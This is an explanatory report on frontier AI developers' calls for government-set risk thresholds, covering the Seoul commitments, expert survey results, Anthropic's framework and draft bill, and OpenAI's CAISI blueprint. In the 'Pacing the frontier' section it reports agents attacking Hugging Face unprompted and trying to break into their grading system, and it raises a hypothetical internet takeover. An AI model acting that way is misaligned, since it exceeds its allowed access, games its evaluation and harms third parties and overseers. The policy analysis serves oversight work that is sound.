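# Frontier AI developers' public calls for governments to set risk thresholds

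## What it means to set a risk threshold for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. All three, along with the Frontier Model Forum, have said publicly that private companies should not decide alone how much danger from such models society accepts. The Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members fund it, and it publishes technical briefs on safety practice, including how to measure training compute and choose thresholds.

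The requests differ substantially. For example, Anthropic has asked for a government power to block models, while OpenAI has asked for public rules without a government veto. Comparing the requests requires some idea of what a government would do when setting a level of acceptable risk, which is unclear because people in AI policy use "threshold" to mean at least three different things.

### Risk, capability and coverage

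Engineers and regulators define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Industries that set two limits usually require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). For AI, the paper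 suggests a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left blank.

A capability threshold specifies an ability that calls for extra safeguards once a model has it. Under OpenAI's safety policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reproduces this threshold. Capability thresholds are appealing largely because a developer can test for them, at least roughly, before anyone has come to harm.

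Finally, a coverage threshold decides which companies or models a rule applies to. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer), and puts heavier duties on its provider. Other coverage thresholds use revenue or spending. Koessler and colleagues accept training compute only as a first filter, because compute is a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. A legislature that moves the compute threshold changes how many companies have to comply, but does not decide how much risk those companies may impose.

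The term "risk threshold" has no settled meaning. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first safety policy, from 2023, used "risk thresholds" to refer to levels of capability. So a company that says it supports risk thresholds may mean any of several things.

### What a capability threshold leaves open

Suppose a model has crossed OpenAI's capability threshold for biology. The company adds safeguards by filtering dangerous questions, monitoring accounts, and tightening security around the model. The risk that remains after these safeguards is usually called residual risk. Someone then has to judge whether it is small enough. The capability threshold doesn't help with that judgment, because it only marks the point at which the model's risk becomes a concern.

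In the passages that METR excerpts, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced described its safeguards as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". Neither phrase contains a quantity, and in both cases the company decides what counts as sufficient or acceptable.

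Suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to use a model to build a weapon that kills 1,000 people, and that without safeguards one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. That is one attack a year on average. Safeguards that defeat 99% of attempts would reduce this to one a century, and the company could truthfully say it had cut the risk by 99%. But Koessler and colleagues report a UK limit for the transport of dangerous substances that treats one accident killing 1,000 people every 10,000 years as unacceptable. One attack a century is 100 times more frequent than that. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter than the British one for the same number of deaths. The capability threshold is the same throughout this example, so whether the model may be sold depends entirely on the limit set for residual risk, and regulators in rich, cautious countries have set very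 different limits.

The gap can also make companies too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set that way may hold back a useful model even when malicious actors have no access to it or society has already improved its defences.

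### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, sixteen frontier developers formally took on the job of setting thresholds when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

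The central promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) is that each company will set its own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company explains how it arrived at its thresholds and gives examples of intolerable situations. It proceeds with a model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model. Before the next summit, in France, each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

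The commitments are voluntary and give governments a small role. Companies are to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The company therefore picks the threshold, estimates the risk, and judges whether the estimate is under the threshold. The commitments also allow a company to define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, so a signatory can comply fully without stating how much risk it accepts. METR counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. IBM, one of the original signatories, had only summarised its existing governance practices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents.

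On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as saying that companies would establish the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the thresholds "where risks become severe". But the examples the countries agreed on were capabilities, such as giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight, and none included a probability. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promises at the time and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany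 them.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues published their paper a month after Seoul, and it is the most careful attempt from that period to explain how the two kinds of threshold could work together. They recommend first deciding how much risk of a given harm is acceptable, then building risk models that trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, including who might misuse it, what steps they would have to complete, and what could stop them. The company uses these risk models to work out the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit without safeguards, and which safeguards would bring it back under. That level of capability becomes the trigger. In daily work the company still tests for the capability, as it does now, but it has a stated reason for where it set the trigger. US nuclear regulators similarly use general safety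 goals to decide which requirements to impose on power plants.

A risk threshold can use the same unit, deaths or dollars, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company would not unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once an expensive model is ready for release, that whatever risk it turned out to carry is acceptable.

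The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well, as Koessler and colleagues concede. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and on weak points in society. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, though they would give the thresholds more weight if estimates became more reliable. For example, a company that breached a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, and the regulator might have a veto.

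A related worry is that a limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates, which is easy to do when the risks are so uncertain. The proposed remedies are outside assessors and checks by the regulator, which may eventually have to make its own estimates. This seems right, since a published threshold does little if only the company selling a model can determine whether the model meets it.

Others object that the makers of a general-purpose technology, like electricity, can't foresee all its uses and shouldn't have to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that this is a reason to specify which harms count. They show that this involves many choices, including what period to cover, whether to count harm worldwide or only at home, and whether to count all harm or only the increase that the model causes. If only the increase counts, and each company includes its competitors'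 expected models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. An outside body could close that loophole by setting one baseline for everybody, which no company can do by itself.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is difficult because it means weighing lives against benefits, and present people against future ones. The paper argues that companies already make this decision implicitly each time they release a model. It holds that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limit, because the harms would fall largely on people outside the companies, but that companies should set it where regulators have not.

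### Whom experts would trust to set thresholds

The OECD, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts on who should set thresholds, among other questions (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. A separate public consultation, which opened in late July, had 45 participants. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Between 126 and 128 of them answered the question of who should set thresholds.

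| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

The statement in the first row had the least support of any in the survey. The experts did not want to leave thresholds to governments either. They were evenly split on a joint arrangement in which governments set outer bounds and companies set their own thresholds within them, which is fairly close to what Donelan had described in Seoul.

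Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (average score 1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and government authorities can enforce (1.46), and they supported setting a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25). The average was exactly zero on whether a breach should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The central idea of the 2024 paper, that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds, got only mild support (0.54), with private-sector respondents about neutral and everyone else in favour.

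Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive, and the evidence supports no stronger reading. Many of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of policy experts. Nobody asked respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, and Jonas Schuett, the lead author, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Still, a score of −1.43 is far from neutral, and it seems unlikely that a somewhat different sample would have supported leaving the companies in sole charge.

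### Two scales for comparing proposals

"Government should set the threshold" can therefore mean many things. Two scales help to sort these meanings for the comparison in later sections. Neither scale comes from the works above.

One scale is specificity, or how far the government goes towards stating a level of acceptable risk:

1. The government has some role, such as receiving reports.
2. It names a body that judges whether the risk is acceptable, without telling that body what test to apply.
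3. It adopts a standard in words. ALARP is one.
4. It adopts a number, like aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour.

For the third and fourth steps, the government can ratify (publicly approve) a threshold that a company or an expert body has proposed, instead of devising its own.

Agencies can also be ranked by how much power they have. An agency may be able to observe test results and incident reports. It may be able to advise a developer or the public that a model looks too dangerous. Or it may be able to block the model's release or training, even if the developer disagrees.

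A proposal can be high on one scale and low on the other. An agency with a precise number but no power to block could only object if a company exceeded it. An agency that can block but has no standard would in effect set the acceptable level of risk case by case, so a developer could not know beforehand what it had to achieve. US aviation is at the top of both scales, with a written figure and a regulator that can refuse to certify an aircraft.

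## Anthropic's request for a government power to block models

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic mostly asked governments to make companies disclose what they were doing. It did not make its detailed request for a government power to block a model's release until June 2026.

### From a voluntary policy to transparency laws

Anthropic adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, and Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. The company itself would judge whether that had happened. That November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UK's AI Safety Summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He said companies would learn by trial which requirements worked, and legislators could later copy those.

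In October 2024 Anthropic called for what it termed "targeted regulation". It urged governments to act within 18 months and to require developers to publish safety frameworks like its own, with some way of checking compliance. Its narrower proposal of July 2025 would have required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their tests, and made it illegal to lie about compliance, with penalties for doing so. The proposal would not have given any official the power to decide that a model's safeguards were inadequate.

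Amodei later explained this caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He says Anthropic could already see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the main risks. Amodei says Anthropic ran into this problem with its own policy, where the least useful requirements on a fixed list could easily take up 95% of the compliance work (an illustrative figure). A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when that happens, but a legislature will find it much harder to rewrite a statute. Meanwhile, transparency laws would provide evidence for a better-aimed statute later.

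His second, political reason is that few policymakers took the dangers seriously, so transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs seemed to be "all that was possible". The earlier position was therefore partly a judgment about what legislators would accept and doesn't show that Anthropic thought disclosure would be enough.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone

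Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short, and it may now continue if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, which outside reviewers examine, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The policy also separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from the more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry.

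Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stops alone may not make the world safer. Suppose three companies are each close to building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and one stops because its safeguards aren't ready while the other two carry on. The public still faces most of the danger, and the most cautious company now has less influence over the technology and the standards other companies follow.

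The same reasoning supports public rules. A law that binds all three companies prevents competitors from overtaking whichever one stops first. It can also set requirements that no company would adopt alone. If Anthropic is right that the strictest safeguards only make sense when everyone has them, only a government or an agreement among all the leading developers can bring them about.

One drawback is that a company in a close race now has a standing reason not to stop, and the company itself partly judges whether the race is close. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, listed version 3.0 among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, saying that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, reproduced the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But anyone who accepts Calvin's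 complaint has more reason to want a public rule. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between 2 April and 8 July. Each may have been an improvement, but outsiders cannot rely much on limits that a company can revise about once a month.

### What changed by June 2026

Amodei says in the June essay that the risks have arrived. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares the essay's title, says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei thinks biological risks may follow soon, and that serious risks from AI systems acting autonomously may come not long after.

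Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He favours regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Developers would have to submit their models to technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. Amodei accepts that AI may later come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that it might then need stricter measures. But he does not want to legislate for that stage yet, for the same reason he gave for waiting in 2024.

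Vulnerabilities in widely used software are good evidence that a model can do large-scale harm, but weaker evidence about biology or loss of control, where Amodei is extrapolating. But his argument for acting early doesn't depend on the extrapolation being certain, because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he says models can change completely in that time.

### Which developers and risks the framework covers

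Anthropic (2026) turned this position into a detailed proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. Half of it covers society's defences against biological and cyber attacks, and the other half sets out what developers should be required to do.

The obligations would apply to a developer that meets two thresholds. It must develop models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations to train, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. It must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained an equally large model on a small budget would be exempt, even if the model was dangerous. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on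 capabilities. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Developers would have to assess four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. The last is included because AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself, could make the other three dangers arrive sooner or become greater. Anthropic believes these are the areas where frontier models could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term. The framework leaves other harms, such as those to children or consumers, to other laws.

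### Risk reports and independent evaluators

Each developer would publish and follow a safety framework, name the corporate officer responsible for it, and certify every year that it had complied. When it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones, or had materially weaker safeguards, it would publish a system card (a document describing the model's abilities and test results). It would also report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the agency within 15 days of discovering them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

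The most important document for setting thresholds is the risk report, which each developer would publish at least every six months. The report would cover the models that the company offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones that it uses internally. For each of the four categories the developer would explain:

- what its models can do and what has changed since the last report
- how someone could use those abilities to cause harm
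- which safeguards stand in the way
- how much risk remains once they are in place.

The final item is residual risk, which capability thresholds do not determine. Anthropic wants the public version to include enough of the reasoning for an outsider to judge the level of risk much as someone with full access would. Developers could redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they would have to note the nature of each redaction.

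The framework also states that "self-assessment is not enough". Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the company's most capable models, and question its staff. It would then publish a review of the report, including any disagreement about the overall level of risk. Developers could keep confidential material out of the review but generally could not prevent the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

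Since a developer would choose its evaluator, it could look for a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators be randomly assigned to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from public money or a common industry fund, so that none depends on the company it examines. These remedies are sensible, but Anthropic offers most of them as possibilities and admits that a mature body of evaluators does not yet exist. A law with only the minimum requirements would still let developers choose their own evaluators.

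### What the agency could do

Some of the enforcement provisions are firm recommendations. The agency could seek civil penalties if a developer failed to carry out the required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue. The law would also forbid materially misleading statements and protect employees who report dangers.

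Anthropic is more tentative about letting the government block models. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and describes possible approaches. In the main one, an agency reviews the published documents and the evaluator's findings for any of four violations.

| Violation | Who makes the underlying judgment |
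|---|---|
| The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation | The agency, by checking the record |
| The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested | The agency |
| The evaluator had too little time or access | The agency |
| A risk assessment or evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards | The developer or the evaluator |

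If the agency found a violation, it could fine a developer for deploying a model without adequately mitigating its risks. It could bar the developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict access to a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court to obtain any of these remedies. This would slow the agency down, so if a catastrophe were imminent, the framework would allow the courts to fast-track the case or the agency to impose a temporary remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In either version, a developer could challenge the decision through expedited judicial review, and the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike.

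This is less like aviation than Amodei's comparison suggests. An aircraft maker can't put a new type of airliner into service until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer would not need approval for each release, and its system card would be due when it deployed the model. The evaluator's reviews would be regular and tied to risk reports. So the agency would most likely intervene after a violation, by restricting the model or holding back the developer's next one. That could still be a strong deterrent, because a frontier developer loses a lot of money if it can't release new models. But it works less well than certification for harms that happen quickly and can't be undone.

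### Cabined discretion, and who judges the risk

One of the safeguards against overreach is an option Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", meaning confined discretion. Under this option, the agency may pursue a remedy only for one of the four listed violations, not on the basis of its own assessment of risk.

Suppose a government agency's scientists test a model and conclude that it would substantially help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer's risk report says the safeguards hold, and a qualified evaluator with good access agrees. Under cabined discretion, the agency could not seek to restrict the model, even if its scientists were right. It could argue that the evaluator had too little time or was not competent, but it would then have to win an argument about the evaluator's work rather than about the risk its scientists found.

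Anthropic's best reason for such a rule is the risk of political abuse. An official who can block a product based on a personal judgment about future danger can also use that power to punish a company or favour its competitor. Anthropic had reason to take this risk seriously, since the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, made a similar point about a later Anthropic draft, in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency shutdown powers if they didn't trust the executive branch, because those are the powers a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse.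 With a list of violations, developers also know in advance what could get them into trouble, and a court can review something more definite than an official's forecast.

In practice, the rule moves the decision about acceptable risk to the evaluator. The only listed violation that concerns danger itself depends on the developer or the evaluator finding significant risk, and the developer has a motive to rate its own risk lower because a finding of significant risk would give the agency grounds to act against it. The agency would then decide whether to act on the finding, and in the court version a judge would make the final decision on the remedy. Neither the agency nor the judge could start the process on grounds of danger if the developer and the evaluator had both called the risk low.

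A private expert, quite possibly chosen by the developer, would decide whether the remaining risk was too high. This would require judging what counts as a "significant" risk, and two competent evaluators might disagree. A regulator could still make its own risk estimate, as Koessler and colleagues thought it might have to, but the limits on its discretion would prevent it from acting on the result.

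In its framework, Anthropic says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluator's job, and that a public evaluation service might eventually replace the private evaluators. A finding by government scientists could then count as the independent evaluation. If those scientists worked in a separate office from the officials who enforce the law, a public body could judge risk with some protection against political abuse. If they worked in the same office, the limits on officials' discretion would restrict very little. Anthropic does not choose between these designs.

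Cabined discretion is optional, and Anthropic says policymakers can mix and match the remedies and safeguards. Two legislatures could therefore both claim to follow the framework but create agencies with very different powers. One agency might be able to restrict a model immediately on its own assessment, while the other might only be able to ask a court for a fine after an evaluator had reported a significant risk. Only the first would count as able to block a model on the second scale in the previous section, which ranks agencies by power.

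### The essay is firmer than the framework

Amodei's June essay seems to make a more definite demand than the framework. He writes that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards, whereas the framework offers lawmakers possible approaches, including a lighter one they could start with. The essay also calls for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold, which sounds more like checking every large model than regularly reviewing risk reports.

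When the essay discusses specific elements, however, it also uses "block or deter". A fine can deter a release even if nobody has the power to prevent it. Amodei wants the power to apply where a model presents "unacceptable risks" in light of a third party's assessment, but he doesn't say who decides whether a model does. The most natural reading is that the government decides after hearing from the evaluator. Limiting the government's discretion would rule out that reading. He agrees with the framework that the power should cover only the four risk categories and that the law should protect developers against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

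Offering a range of options is defensible. Anthropic says in the framework that it is more confident about some parts than others, and a company that would be subject to the law perhaps shouldn't dictate how its regulator works. But the options differ on the central question of who decides, so a legislator can't tell from Anthropic's support for the framework which answer the company prefers.

A draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress gives some indication of how this power would work. The news outlet Politico obtained the confidential draft in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators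 would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger to it within 72 hours. Even if Commerce agreed about the danger, it could not suspend the model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension. No other federal agency or official could independently halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded to criticism of the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the aim was to let Commerce, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He also said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law. The draft is still the clearest evidence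 of how the company would specify the options in a statute, and it gives a judge the power to order a suspension.

### Pacing the frontier

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that controls on deployment were enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work has time to keep up. He distinguishes this from halting progress.

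Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that was grading their performance. Amodei worries, without offering a calculated probability, that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Rules about releases would not be enough, since the agents did their damage during testing.

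The essay proposes three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. The step fixes a weakness in the June framework, under which an evaluator mainly reviews reports written by the developer. Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz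 credits the companies with letting evaluators in but thinks they have stopped short of employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can breach antitrust law. Government would have a smaller role than in the June proposal, because the companies would work out the limits and the state would make it lawful for them to do so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards while regulation is being developed.

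Finally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei doesn't think democracies should stop and wait for that coordination. He thinks a slowdown has to preserve the American lead, which is one reason he also supports export controls on chips.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, returns to government authority in what Amodei calls an early outline of possible legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles. Developers would assess the risk of a new frontier model when they begin to train it, when they begin to use it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test and audit the models, and the authorities could follow a clear procedure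 to stop training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable. Developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators. After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. The authorities could also stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not meet the standard for its level of capability.

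That power is much wider than the one in the June framework, which concerned deployment, and it also goes beyond Anthropic's draft bill. Cimino said in October that some of the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

In the meantime, Anthropic voluntarily postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. It also planned to try a 14-day waiting period. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that this is shorter than the period Amodei wants in law. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone, even after dropping its pledge. But the company chose when to slow down and for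 how long, and Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

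## OpenAI's request for public rules without a government veto

OpenAI, like Anthropic, says private companies should not make these decisions alone, and it has asked Congress to make safety tests, audits and incident reports compulsory. But under its proposal, a developer could release a model even if a government agency had tested it and advised against release. OpenAI's first statements on the subject, in 2023, leaned toward a government veto.

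### From licensing to a company framework

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, lists OpenAI as supporting licensing or testing requirements for models above a certain capability level. It also cites "Governance of superintelligence", a 2023 post, for OpenAI's support of a global regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices civilian nuclear energy. Wei and colleagues found no such request from Google DeepMind or Anthropic, though they spent only about nine hours searching.

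An authority that grants licences can also refuse them, so OpenAI's early position allowed for a government veto, which the company argued against three years later.

In the meantime, OpenAI built up its own *Preparedness Framework*, whose 15 April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Models at the "High" level need safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level above it also need them during development. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the development safeguards. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may take feedback from the US government when it chooses which dangers to track, but no official has a role in judging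 whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI also says in the framework that "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in AI News) if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions to this, starting with a promise to rigorously confirm that the situation had changed.

The argument for the clause, much like Anthropic's for dropping its pledge, is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm if a competitor's unprotected model offers the same help. But the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's limits, and OpenAI itself judges when to relax its own. This resembles the loophole Koessler and colleagues found in baselines that include competitors' models, and it is another reason to want a public standard.

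In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a companion document for legal compliance but still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What the June 2026 blueprint would require

OpenAI made its most detailed request in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The blueprint says that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation.

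The first part of the plan would turn the core requirements shared by state laws in California, New York and Illinois into a national law, which would displace state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to test their models for dangers including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would have to add safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was "appropriately managed". They would also publish their safety frameworks, protect the weights of unreleased models, report critical incidents involving deployed models, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI wants enforceable penalties for companies that fail in these duties and opposes any blanket protection from liability.

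The second part concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI proposes to build it up in stages:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and funds it. Its director reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official, and it gets faster hiring, help from the national security agencies, and computers on which it can handle classified material.
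2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the law requires developers to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI examines what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk the deployed system poses.
3. CAISI recommends changes. Its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer decides whether to release the model, and has to publish the findings and its response to them.
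4. If CAISI misses a deadline set by statute, for lack of staff, hardware or any other reason, the developer may release the model without penalty.

Separately, assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers above a certain capability threshold. They would look at what pre-release tests can miss, such as how a company uses its strongest models internally and how far it has automated its own research. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but OpenAI doesn't say what should happen to a system that is evaluated and does badly.

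CAISI could observe and advise, while an agency under some versions of Anthropic's framework could also restrict a model.

### Why OpenAI does not want a gatekeeper

OpenAI's most practical reason for this design is that CAISI isn't ready. A new agency that gets large responsibilities before it has the staff for them will do the work badly or slowly, so OpenAI wants Congress to add duties only as CAISI gains the people and equipment to perform them.

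The company also defends what it calls iterative deployment, releasing successive versions of a model and learning from how people use each one. A full government review of every update would slow this down. OpenAI therefore wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and wants developers to be free to use other testers before or alongside CAISI. It argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper".

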